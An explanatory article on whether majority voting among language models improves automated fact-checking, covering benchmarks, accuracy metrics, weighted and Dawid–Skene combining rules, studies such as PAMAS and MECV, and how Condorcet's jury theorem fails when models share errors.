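# Voting among language models to detect misinformation, and whether it reduces their errors

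## What does it mean for language models to vote on a claim?

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether a statement is true. Much of that software now runs on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models make mistakes, and a common way to try to reduce them is voting, which means asking several models, or one model several times, and using the most common answer.

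In this field, a *claim* is a statement that someone can check against evidence. A *verdict* is the label that a system gives it, such as "supported" or "refuted". A *voter* is anything that returns its own verdict for the count, and the voters together make up a *panel*. Under *majority vote*, the panel returns the verdict that more than half of its voters gave. With more than two labels, no verdict may reach a majority, and systems then usually return the most frequent one, the *plurality*. Models often make the same mistake on the same claim, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a verdict is correct than it seems.

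### One claim, from search to verdict

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides fact-checking into four stages: detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting the verdict and writing a justification. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a report on a competition between fact-checking systems, gives an example. In November 2020 the US congressman Morgan Griffith claimed that the USA had succeeded in reducing its greenhouse emissions in previous years. Human annotators broke the claim into questions that a search could answer. Gross US emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472.3 million in 2017, which supports the claim. But a third question was whether emissions rose after 2017, and the annotators found an estimated 3.4% increase in 2018. They labelled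 the claim "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking".

The competing systems had to reach a verdict on their own. The organisers' simple baseline starts with a store of web documents, on average 955 per claim. It ranks their sentences by similarity to the claim and keeps the top 100. A language model turns those into question-and-answer pairs, a second model picks the best three, and a third uses them to reach a verdict. Newer systems give the whole task to an agent, a model that decides what to search for next. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes leaving an agent to work overnight on 82 photos from X. Caulfield thought the checks were brilliant but still wanted a human to validate them.

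Searching for evidence makes a large difference to accuracy. On 500 claims from the competition's development set, *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists an accuracy of 53.2% for GPT-4o with no evidence and 72.4% for InFact, a system that gives the same model retrieved documents. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports a similar pattern for 15 models on more than 6,000 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. However, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) notes that the standard pipeline assumes its evidence documents are factual. If the search returns a propaganda site, the model will reach a wrong verdict even if it reads the site carefully.

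Systems can add voting to this process at several points. The simplest design gives several models the same evidence and has each return a verdict. Another design, which takes fewer resources, runs a single model several times with some randomness in how it generates text. Each voter can also have its own *retrieval path*, such as a separate query, search engine, database or single document. Voters may also answer from memory without any evidence, which researchers call *reference-free* judging. Judging with a supplied source text is called *grounded*. In some systems, the voters read one another's arguments before the verdict, which is known as debate.

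The choice can change the verdict on Griffith's claim. Suppose three voters read different evidence. One finds only the figures for 2007 and 2017 and returns "supported", another finds only the rise in 2018 and returns "refuted", and the third finds everything and returns "conflicting evidence". The vote is tied until two more voters join who find only the figures for 2007 and 2017. "Supported", the wrong verdict, then wins with three of the five votes because a plain count gives the best-informed voter the same weight as everyone else.

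### Why anyone wants a second opinion

Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. It tested ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Google's Gemini, and logged 39 major errors in five months. The chatbots later answered some of the questions correctly, but got others wrong even after Full Fact had published its own check. The count doesn't give an error rate, because fact-checkers look for hard cases, but it shows that current models fail on the kind of material people want checked.

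One of the fakes seemed to show a broken window inside a Ryanair cabin. It spread after a real incident in which a passenger nearly went out of a plane's window. The picture was AI-generated and does not match real photos of the damage, according to Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane*. Most of the models called it real, so a majority vote among them would also have been wrong, and a user would probably have trusted the vote more than a single model's answer.

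Chatbots did better in a trial that Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. The US broadcaster NPR ran the trial with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false stories online. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread, and they did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Much of the difference from Full Fact's result is probably due to the choice of material, because somebody had already identified these narratives as false. A year earlier, however, six chatbots, including Claude and Copilot, repeated a fabricated quotation from the leader of Moldova's parliament as fact in a test described by Euronews (2025). Several of them linked to the same network of Russian sites.

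Some errors appear in a chatbot's answer one day and not the next. For its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and annotated the answers to 22 of them by hand. Many answers were accurate throughout, but a handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency. Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer could plausibly remove such errors. It would do little about another problem the report found, which is that several models gave a single answer as if it applied across the UK when the rules differ between its four nations.

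The answer can also depend on which model a person asks. The largest recent figures on this come from *Beyond Benchmarks*, but they deserve some caution because the study is by Lenz, a company that runs a fact-checking platform and so has a stake in the result. Lenz gave 1,000 claims from its users to five models with web search (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5) and had each choose from five labels between "true" and "false". The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims that received a verdict from all five, and no label won a majority on 11%.

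Much of that disagreement is mild. The two most different verdicts were adjacent on the scale, such as "true" and "mostly true", for 40% of the claims, and two or more steps apart for 23%. One model answered "true" and another "false" on only 34 claims.

Lenz had no correct labels, so the study measures disagreement rather than error and can't show whether the majority was right. But disagreement does imply a minimum number of errors. If each claim has exactly one right label, a lone dissent means at least one wrong verdict, two dissents mean at least two, and a panel with no majority means at least three. Across Lenz's counts, that adds up to at least 1,130 wrong verdicts out of 4,985, or nearly 23%, though many were near misses.

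### The test sets

To check whether a majority is right, researchers need claims with known answers. Four collections of such claims appear repeatedly in this literature, and the meaning of "supported" differs slightly among them.

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info" according to Wikipedia alone. Under their strict rules, "Shakira is Canadian" counts as "not enough info" even beside a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. A model that votes "refuted" is marked wrong, although most readers would agree with it.

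*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), the source of the Griffith example, is closer to the misinformation people encounter. It contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, and the competition added 1,215 newer ones. Each claim has one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherrypicking. People find these hard to apply too. The annotators' agreement was 0.619 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The competition gave no credit for a correct verdict based on poor evidence. The winning team scored 63% on that measure, compared with 11% for the baseline.

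For the SciFact dataset, Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, paired 1,409 scientific claims with a collection of 5,183 research abstracts. They labelled pairs of claims and abstracts by whether the abstract supports the claim, refutes it, or gives no information about it. They avoided labelling claims true or false outright, since that would take a systematic review by experts.

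*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a test of about 13,000 claims from ten existing datasets. Each claim comes with a document and a human judgement of whether the document supports it. Language models wrote most of the claims, in summaries and answers to questions, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a text is faithful to its source. A false claim counts as supported if the document makes the same false claim. Good results on this benchmark are relevant to checking rumours but do not guarantee good results on that task.

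### Counting the errors

As an invented example, suppose a system checks 200 claims, 40 true and 160 false, and either accepts each one as true or rejects it.

| | System passes it | System rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| True claim (40) | 36 true accepts | 4 |
| False claim (160) | 32 false accepts | 128 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, which here is (36 + 128) / 200, or 82%. But a system that rejected every claim would score 80%. Likewise, 61% of the claims in AVeriTeC's development set are refuted, so GPT-4o's accuracy of 53.2% without evidence is worse than answering "refuted" every time.

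*Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of right verdicts on true claims and the share on false claims. Here that is ½ × (36/40 + 128/160), or 85%, while the system that rejects everything gets 50%. LLM-AggreFact uses this measure.

*F1* measures performance on one label at a time. For the label "true", it combines precision, the share of passed claims that are true (36 of 68), with recall, the share of true claims that the system passes (36 of 40). It equals twice the number of true claims passed, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false claims passed and the true claims missed, which gives 72 / (72 + 32 + 4), or 0.67. For the label "false", the same table gives 0.88, so an F1 score means little unless its label is known. Many papers average F1 over all the labels and call the result macro-F1. SciFact uses a version of F1 that scores the abstracts a system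 retrieves and labels.

For misinformation, the most useful number is often the *false-accept rate*, the share of false claims that the system passes as true. Here it is 32/160, or 20%, and the true-accept rate is 36/40, or 90%. Nearly half of the claims that this system passes (32 of 68) are false despite these tolerable-looking rates, because 160 of the 200 claims it judged were false.

### Where the idea came from

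Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced voting by a single model in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model write out its reasoning on a problem 40 times, with some randomness, and took the most frequent final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Textbooks such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) now teach the method as standard.

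None of this work tested fact-checking. Wang and colleagues reasoned that correct solutions tend to agree on one answer while wrong ones differ. The textbook adds that the correct answer can therefore win the vote even if a model gives it only 30% of the time, provided the model's errors are diverse. Errors can be diverse on a maths problem, which has endless wrong answers, but not on a claim that is either supported or refuted, which has only one. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, voting raised PaLM's accuracy by 6.3 points, about a third of the gain on GSM8K, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

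The use of panels of different models draws heavily on *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which proposed a "panel of LLM evaluators". Its panel had three small models from three companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They decided by majority vote whether an answer to a question matched a reference answer. Measured by kappa, the panel's agreement with human judges was closer than that of GPT-4, a larger model that was not a member. The panel also cost less than a seventh as much to run.

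That comparison shows that three cheap models can replace one expensive one. It does not show how much the voting contributed. For that, the panel has to face its own members, and the paper's figures allow it on three sets of questions:

| Agreement with humans (kappa) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (outside the panel) | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
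| Best of the three members | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel compares very well with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 did badly with the standard prompt. When the team told GPT-4 not to overthink, its score on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel scores between 0.02 and 0.03 higher than its average member on every set. It beats its best member by 0.014 on one set and 0.004 on another, but on HotpotQA it scores below Haiku, the best member there.

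The average member is the right baseline for someone who doesn't know which model to trust and would otherwise pick one at random. Someone with a few hundred labelled claims can find the best model and use it alone, so for them the panel has to beat the best member. They must choose that model on different claims from those used for scoring, or luck will inflate its score. The table is slightly unfair to the panel in this respect, since the best member is chosen separately for each column; Haiku alone averages 0.839 over the three sets and the panel 0.845. A later paper can report that panels fail to beat their best member without contradicting anything Verga and colleagues measured.

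## How are the voters made to differ, and how are their verdicts combined?

A vote can correct an error only if enough voters avoid it, so people who build panels try to make the voters differ. They can vary the randomness in a model's output, its instructions, the model itself, the evidence, or the part of the claim that each voter checks.

### What can differ between voters

The cheapest method is to run one model several times. This can cancel occasional errors on claims that the model usually judges correctly, but not errors that it makes on most runs. Shuffling the evidence between runs can also remove errors that depend on where the evidence appears in the prompt. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that moving the same evidence to different places in a long prompt changed accuracy, more for some models than for others. However, every run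 still uses the same model and documents, so the runs share misreadings and bad sources.

Voters can also get different prompts or roles, such as sceptical editor or statistician. This could cancel errors that depend on the wording of a prompt, but it doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested such changes by having ten recent models judge whether 600 answers to exam questions matched a known correct answer. The models were 96.5% accurate on average, and much of their disagreement was over 47 ambiguous answers. On those, changing the detail of the prompt flipped 17.5% of verdicts, and changing the model flipped 36.5%.

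The longest prompts changed verdicts mainly by making the models stricter. Wrong acceptances fell from 81% of all errors to 52%, but accuracy barely changed. Mixing strict and lenient prompts may therefore change the type of errors more than their number.

Using different models can cancel errors that come from one company's training. In a separate test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. With the prompt and rating scale held fixed, groups of three different models had 28% less bias than a single judge on sentiment and 19% less on toxicity. Varying only the prompt helped less. But different models can still share errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) lists overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts as things they have in common. A rumour that is widespread online, for example,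 has probably reached every model. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests how much shared errors can reduce the value of adding judges.

If each voter searches for evidence in its own way, the vote can correct for a single failed search, such as one that uses a badly worded query or a search engine that ranks a propaganda site first. The voters can still share an error if many sites have copied the same falsehood. Separate searches can also create errors because each voter may see less of the evidence, as in the invented panel on Morgan Griffith's claim about US emissions.

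Finally, each voter can check a different part of the claim. *Fact in Fragments* (2025) breaks a claim into "atomic facts", small statements that a model can check separately, and retrieves evidence for each. This helps when a model would otherwise miss one detail of a long claim. But if the split drops a qualification such as "per person", no voter can detect the omission. A majority vote also makes no sense here, because the verdicts are about different statements, and a claim with four true parts and one false part is not true.

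### The combining rules

Different rules can return different verdicts from the same votes. Suppose each of the five voters in the Griffith example, where "conflicting evidence" was correct, also states a probability for each verdict, and someone has measured its accuracy on earlier claims. The numbers are invented:

| Voter | Verdict | Past accuracy | Supported | Refuted | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
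| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | supported | 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | refuted | 60% | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | conflicting | 85% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

If n(v) of the N voters choose verdict v, majority vote returns v when n(v) > N/2, and plurality returns the verdict with the largest n(v). Both return "supported" for this panel. Unanimity requires n(v) = N, so it would return no verdict here, and a person would have to look at the claim.

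An *accuracy-weighted vote* gives better voters more say. With K possible verdicts, a voter with accuracy p gets the weight

w = ln[(K − 1)p / (1 − p)]

and the verdict with the largest total weight wins. With two verdicts this is ln[p / (1 − p)], the log-odds of being right, and a voter who is right 90% of the time has over five times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time. A voter worse than chance gets a negative weight, so its vote counts against the verdict it chose.

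The formula follows from how much a single vote should change the odds of a verdict. A voter choosing among K verdicts returns the right one with probability p and, if its errors spread evenly, each wrong one with probability (1 − p)/(K − 1). Its vote therefore multiplies the odds of the chosen verdict against each alternative by the ratio of the first probability to the second. If the voters err independently, their factors multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives this derivation for two verdicts.

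In the example, voters 1 to 3 each contribute a factor of 2, so "supported" gets 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. "Refuted" gets 3 and "conflicting evidence" gets 11.3, so the weighted vote narrowly returns "conflicting evidence".

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that no rule using the same information is more accurate than this weighted vote, provided the voters err independently. Equal weights are best when the voters are equally accurate. The weighted panel beats its best member if that member's weight is less than the others' combined weight. Voter 5 has a weight of 2.43 and the others total 3.18, so this panel should beat voter 5 over many claims.

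Treating the voters as independent is a strong assumption. Voters 1 to 3 found the same two figures, so together they are closer to one independent voter than to three, and the factor for "supported" should arguably be 2 instead of 8.

*Averaging* uses the stated probabilities instead of the votes. It returns the verdict with the highest average probability, (1/N) × Σ pᵢ(v), where pᵢ(v) is the probability that voter i gives to verdict v. The averages are 0.35 for "supported", 0.46 for "refuted" and 0.19 for "conflicting evidence". "Refuted" wins although only voter 4 chose it, because voter 4 was almost certain and voters 1 to 3 were hesitant. This is sensible if stated confidence reflects accuracy, but an overconfident voter can change the result.

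One way round this is to count how often a model returns each answer over several runs, rather than use what it states. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* with nine small models on 1,560 general questions, mostly multiple choice. A plain vote was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 75.0% for the best single model. Averaging the answer frequencies raised the group's accuracy to 71.4%, and adding log-odds weights raised it to 76.9%.

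### Weights without answers, and weights from training

Rozza and colleagues never used a correct answer to set those weights. They used a simple version of the *Dawid–Skene model*, which two statisticians published in 1979 and which estimates each voter's error rates from the pattern of agreement. In the full model, each voter has a confusion matrix Cᵢ(c, a), the probability that voter i returns a when the correct verdict is c. If π(c) is the share of claims whose correct verdict is c, then

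P(c | votes) ∝ π(c) × C₁(c, a₁) × … × C_N(c, a_N)

Neither the matrices nor the correct verdicts are known, so the computer estimates each in turn. It can start with the plurality verdicts as provisional answers and count how often each voter departs from them. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the reliable voters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Rozza and colleagues used a single accuracy for each voter instead of a matrix. Their method was right 76.9% of the time, and weights fitted to known answers did no better, at 76.2%. However, most of the gain over the best member came from school maths problems, and the method's average confidence was 99.1%, far above its accuracy.

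The model is weak because it treats agreement as evidence of reliability. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that the model assumes voters err independently given the correct label. Voters who share a false belief agree with one another, so the model may give them more weight and discount the lone voter who is right. The model also assumes that items fall into distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that this assumption can reduce accuracy when the quality being judged is continuous, which could matter for verdicts such as "mostly true".

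Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that, without further assumptions, votes alone can't show whether a panel's verdicts reflect the truth or a bias shared by all the voters, such as a bias toward longer text. Their method rewrites the material to change its length or formatting but not its content, measures how much each voter's score changes, and reduces the influence of those changes. They tested it with 20 small models on LIAR2, a set of political claims. Majority vote was right on 67.8% of the claims, five other rules on 66.1% to 67.8%, and the new method on 68.6%. The choice of rule made little difference on these claims, but the new method's gains were much larger on some other tasks.

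With enough labelled claims, one can train a *combiner*, a small model that predicts the correct verdict from the votes. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of "true" from votes xᵢ as 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)) and fits b and the weights wᵢ to known answers. *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding mistakes in database benchmarks, also considers a more flexible model that takes as input both the votes and estimates of each voter's reliability on the item. Unlike the log-odds formula, training can reduce the joint weight of two voters that duplicate each other. However, weights fitted to last year's rumours may not suit this year's.

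### Asymmetric rules, ties and conflicting evidence

These rules can all treat the verdicts alike, but passing a false claim is often worse than holding back a true one. If passing a false claim is nine times as bad, a system that minimises expected harm should pass a claim only when the probability that it is true exceeds 90%. A system that counts plain votes can apply the same principle by requiring more votes to reach a verdict of "supported" than to reach "refuted". A rule that requires four of five votes for "supported" would not have passed Griffith's claim.

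Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested a veto rule on 14 models that judged feedback on students' faulty programs. Most of the models approved nearly everything, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. When any four models could veto an item, the panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. One member, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% on its own but passed only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These models are now old, and the threshold of four was chosen using labelled data.

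Ties can make a rule asymmetric by accident. An even number of voters can split equally, and an odd number can also tie if there are three or more possible verdicts. A system may break a tie at random, ask another voter or return a default verdict. If a panel of six rejects a claim on a tie, it takes three votes to reject the claim but four to pass it. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) points out this effect in panels that check computer code. Those panels wrongly rejected 33.7% of correct programs when the vote was close, against 7.5% otherwise, though the tie rule may not be the whole cause. Abstentions raise a similar problem, because a majority counted only among the voters who answered can rest on a single vote.

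The label "conflicting evidence" is particularly hard to handle. It describes the evidence as a whole, so a voter who has read only one side has no reason to return it. Models also underuse it when they have both sides. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models on 285 claims from AVeriTeC, and all four sometimes returned "supported" or "refuted" when the right label was "conflicting evidence". They also avoided "not enough evidence" at a comparable rate, so the problem may be a general bias towards definite answers. Voting can make this worse. If five independent voters each return "conflicting evidence" on 40% of the claims that deserve it, and "supported" on the rest, the correct label wins a majority on only 32% of those claims.

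A split between "supported" and "refuted" votes can mean that the evidence conflicts or that some of the voters made a mistake. The vote count is the same in both cases, so returning "conflicting evidence" whenever the votes are split can give the wrong verdict.

### PAMAS and weak signs of deception

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PAMAS*, argue that ordinary panels are bad at detecting deception because most of a deceptive item looks normal. If every voter sees the whole item, the normal material outweighs the suspicious parts, and most voters classify the item as genuine. The few that detect something odd are outvoted, and discussion makes the problem worse. The researchers call this "information drowning".

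PAMAS tries to prevent it by limiting what each voter sees. At the bottom of a hierarchy of 32 agents are 16 Auditors, each of which sees only some of the features that describe an item. For a news article these include clickbait patterns, the number of external links and inconsistencies between the headline and the text. A faint anomaly then makes up a larger part of what an Auditor sees. Above them are 15 Coordinators in three layers, each of which takes a weighted vote of the agents below it. A Coordinator returns "misinformation" if

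Σ wⱼ(2dⱼ − 1) > 0

where dⱼ is 1 for "misinformation" and 0 for "genuine", and wⱼ is its trust in agent j. In the paper's sample record, a vote for "misinformation" with weight 0.73 meets a vote against it with weight 0.41. The sum is 0.32, so the Coordinator returns "misinformation". At the top, a Decision-Maker sees all the features and the Coordinators' verdicts, and can overrule them.

The trust weights start at 1 and change during training on labelled items. PAMAS also drops agents that add little accuracy and mostly duplicate others. To save computation on new items, it first consults only the two most trusted agents in a group and stops if they agree. This can conflict with the aim of preserving minority signals, because an agent that would have spotted an anomaly may never be consulted.

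PAMAS had the highest accuracy on all three test sets:

| Accuracy | Fake or abnormal Amazon accounts | Deceptive reviews | PolitiFact news |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, asked directly | 89.6% | 81.6% | 87.2% |
| Best rival system | 94.5% | 93.1% | 94.7% |
| PAMAS | 97.2% | 96.3% | 96.4% |

The PolitiFact set has 670 articles, a fifth of them used for testing, so the lead there is two or three articles. The other leads are more convincing, but their cause is unclear. PAMAS mixed three language models, while the rival multi-agent systems used one. Wang, Gao and colleagues also did not compare PAMAS with a plain majority vote or with a version of PAMAS in which every Auditor saw everything. Testing the drowning argument would require the second comparison.

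Giving weight to weak signals can lead PAMAS to make errors. In one case described in the paper, most Coordinators had correctly judged a user to be genuine, but the Decision-Maker overruled them because of some suspicious activity. PAMAS also doesn't look anything up. Its features mostly describe style and behaviour, so it could easily miss a false claim in a sober, well-written article.

### A jury for news summaries

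*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) uses a much smaller panel and does check the evidence. Its system, MECV, corrects AI-written summaries of news articles. An orchestrator model, Qwen-Plus, extracts up to ten claims from a summary and writes a search query for each. The evidence consists of the first 2,000 characters of the article, three Wikipedia introductions and five web search results. Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, then rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1.

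The orchestrator has no vote, so that it does not judge its own rewrites of faulty passages. The rule still allows the model that wrote the original summary to be a juror.

MECV averages the two ratings and flags a claim if the result is above 0.5. Neither juror can trigger a flag alone, since ratings of 1 and 0 average exactly 0.5. A summary gets the score of its highest-scoring claim. If four claims score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the maximum of 0.8 sends the summary for correction, whereas the mean of 0.3 would hide the error. But long summaries get more false alarms. If the jury wrongly flags 5% of true claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 30% of summaries made up of seven true claims.

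Xie and Ni tested MECV on 100 summaries, of which 43 were faithful and 57 contained a small planted error. MECV left the faithful ones alone, but it also left most of the errors. The average factuality score, assigned by the orchestrator itself, rose from 81 to 82 out of 100, and from 67 to 69 on the summaries with errors. A separate model scored whether the text followed from a correct reference summary. By this measure, the faulty summaries scored 21 before correction and 25 after, compared with 84 for faithful ones. If a repaired summary scores like a faithful one, that is about four repairs out of 57. With a Llama model as orchestrator, MECV made no edits.

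Three human raters also compared 50 summaries before and after correction, without knowing which was which. Their average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, which is hard to explain given so few edits. Xie and Ni report no results for a single juror or for averaging over claims, so their results don't show that the vote or the worst-claim rule produced even the small gain.

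## When does a majority beat its members, and how do shared errors undo it?

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right when its members err independently. The result, Condorcet's jury theorem, is still the main reason to expect a panel to be more accurate than its members. But panels of language models rarely meet its assumptions, and fairly small departures from them can remove the gain from voting or turn it into a loss.

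### Independent voters of equal accuracy

Suppose a claim is either true or false, and each voter judges it correctly with probability p. The voters err independently, so learning that one of them got a claim wrong tells us nothing about the others. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right, which has probability p³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.7 these come to 0.343 and 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. For any odd number k of voters,

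P(majority right) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where the sum runs over every j greater than k/2, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. The effect of adding voters depends on which side of one half their accuracy lies:

| Voters | Majority accuracy, p = 0.7 | Majority accuracy, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
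| 9 | 0.901 | 0.267 |

Condorcet's theorem says that if each voter's probability of being right, p, is above one half, the accuracy of the majority rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the voters to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. With enough votes, the share that are right settles close to p, so the majority is almost certain to be right if p is above one half. By the same reasoning, it is almost certain to be wrong if p is below one half.

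If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the chance of a wrong majority falls quickly as voters are added. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, use a standard bound under which this chance is at most exp(−2k(p − ½)²), where k is the number of voters and p is the probability that each is right. For 100 voters who are each right 70% of the time, that is less than 0.04%.

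Small panels gain much less. Going from one voter to three adds p(1 − p)(2p − 1) to the accuracy, which is 8.4 percentage points at p = 0.7. The gain peaks at 9.6 points, when p is about 0.79. It is small when p is close to 0.5, because each vote carries little information, and when p is close to 1, because there are few errors to correct. At p = 0.95, three voters gain 4.3 points over one, even if their errors are fully independent.

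Independent voters also disagree often. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that 20 voters, each 90% accurate, produce a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet at least two of them dissent on 61% of questions. The strength of the evidence depends on the margin. With 14 voters, each 70% accurate, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% after an 8–6 split, because six votes on each side cancel out and leave the evidence of two.

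*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists five assumptions behind the theorem: the voters are equally accurate, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they err independently, each chooses exactly one option, and there are exactly two options. A fact-checking panel can violate all five. For example, voters can abstain, and a label such as "conflicting evidence" adds a third option. But unequal accuracy and shared errors weaken the majority's advantage most, and they can do so even on plain true-or-false claims.

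### When one voter is better than the rest

If three independent voters are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, their majority is right 79.2% of the time. This is better than their average accuracy of 70%, but worse than the best voter alone.

The loss comes from claims on which the two weaker voters overrule the strong one. They correct its mistake on 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6% of claims, when it is wrong and both of them are right, but they overturn its correct verdict on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4%, when both of them are wrong. The panel is therefore 10.8 points less accurate than its best member.

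If the best model in a panel of three is right 90% of the time, and the other two are equally accurate, a simple majority vote beats the best model only when the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. The best model's odds of being right are 9 to 1, and the other two, when they agree with each other, match those odds if each has odds of 3 to 1, which is 75% accuracy. Below that, the vote is less accurate than the best model alone. If the other two are each 80% accurate, the panel reaches 92.8%.

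Adding more weak voters restores accuracy slowly. If four voters with accuracy 0.6 join the one with accuracy 0.9, the majority is right 78.6% of the time, slightly less than when only two join. Bringing the panel back to 90% takes more than thirty weak voters, even if all the voters err independently. If each new voter is weaker than the last, the majority's accuracy can fall as the panel grows, to as low as one half, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

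Log-odds weights solve this problem. The voter with 0.9 accuracy gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and each voter with 0.6 accuracy gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can never outvote the strong one, and the panel's accuracy returns to 90%. It can't go higher because the panel always returns the same verdict as its best member, while running three models instead of one.

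Shapley and Grofman's *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* derives these weights by assuming that both answers are equally likely beforehand, which is often untrue in fact-checking. If four claims in five are false, the best rule adds ln 4, or 1.39, to the total for "false" before counting any votes. A voter who is right 80% of the time gets the same weight, so ignoring how common false claims are has the same effect as discarding such a voter's vote for "false".

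*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* proves that if models err independently and the voting rule weights them properly, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. When models share errors, a weaker model that fails on different claims can be more useful than a stronger one. The paper illustrates this with a true-or-false question about whether material moves along nerve fibres in both directions, which it does. A panel of the strongest models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got this wrong because nearly all the GPT models made the same error, while a mixed panel with an average of 72% got it right. This is only one question, so it illustrates the problem but proves little.

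### Claims that mislead everyone

Voters who never communicate may still not be independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts or worked under the same conditions. Most of the chatbots in Full Fact's test called the fake Ryanair photo real, even though they did not consult one another.

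A simple example shows how such a common cause affects a vote. Suppose 20% of claims are misleading, perhaps because copies of the same falsehood fill the web, and each voter judges them correctly with probability 0.1. Each voter judges the other 80%, the ordinary claims, correctly with probability 0.9. Voters err independently within each kind of claim. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the accuracy of a vote among fully independent voters with the same overall accuracy of 74%.

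| Voters | Ordinary claims | Misleading claims | All claims | Full independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.783 | 0.832 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0.795 | 0.886 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.943 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 1 |

Voting removes the occasional errors on ordinary claims, but also the occasional correct verdicts on misleading ones. The panel's overall accuracy still improves because ordinary claims are more common. Nine voters eliminate nearly all the errors on ordinary claims, so adding more barely helps, and accuracy cannot exceed 0.80 with any number of voters.

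Although the panel is more accurate than its members on average, it catches far fewer of the misleading claims. A single voter catches one in ten, while nine voters together catch about one in a thousand. If those claims are the most widely spread rumours, the panel is worse than its members at the job it was built for.

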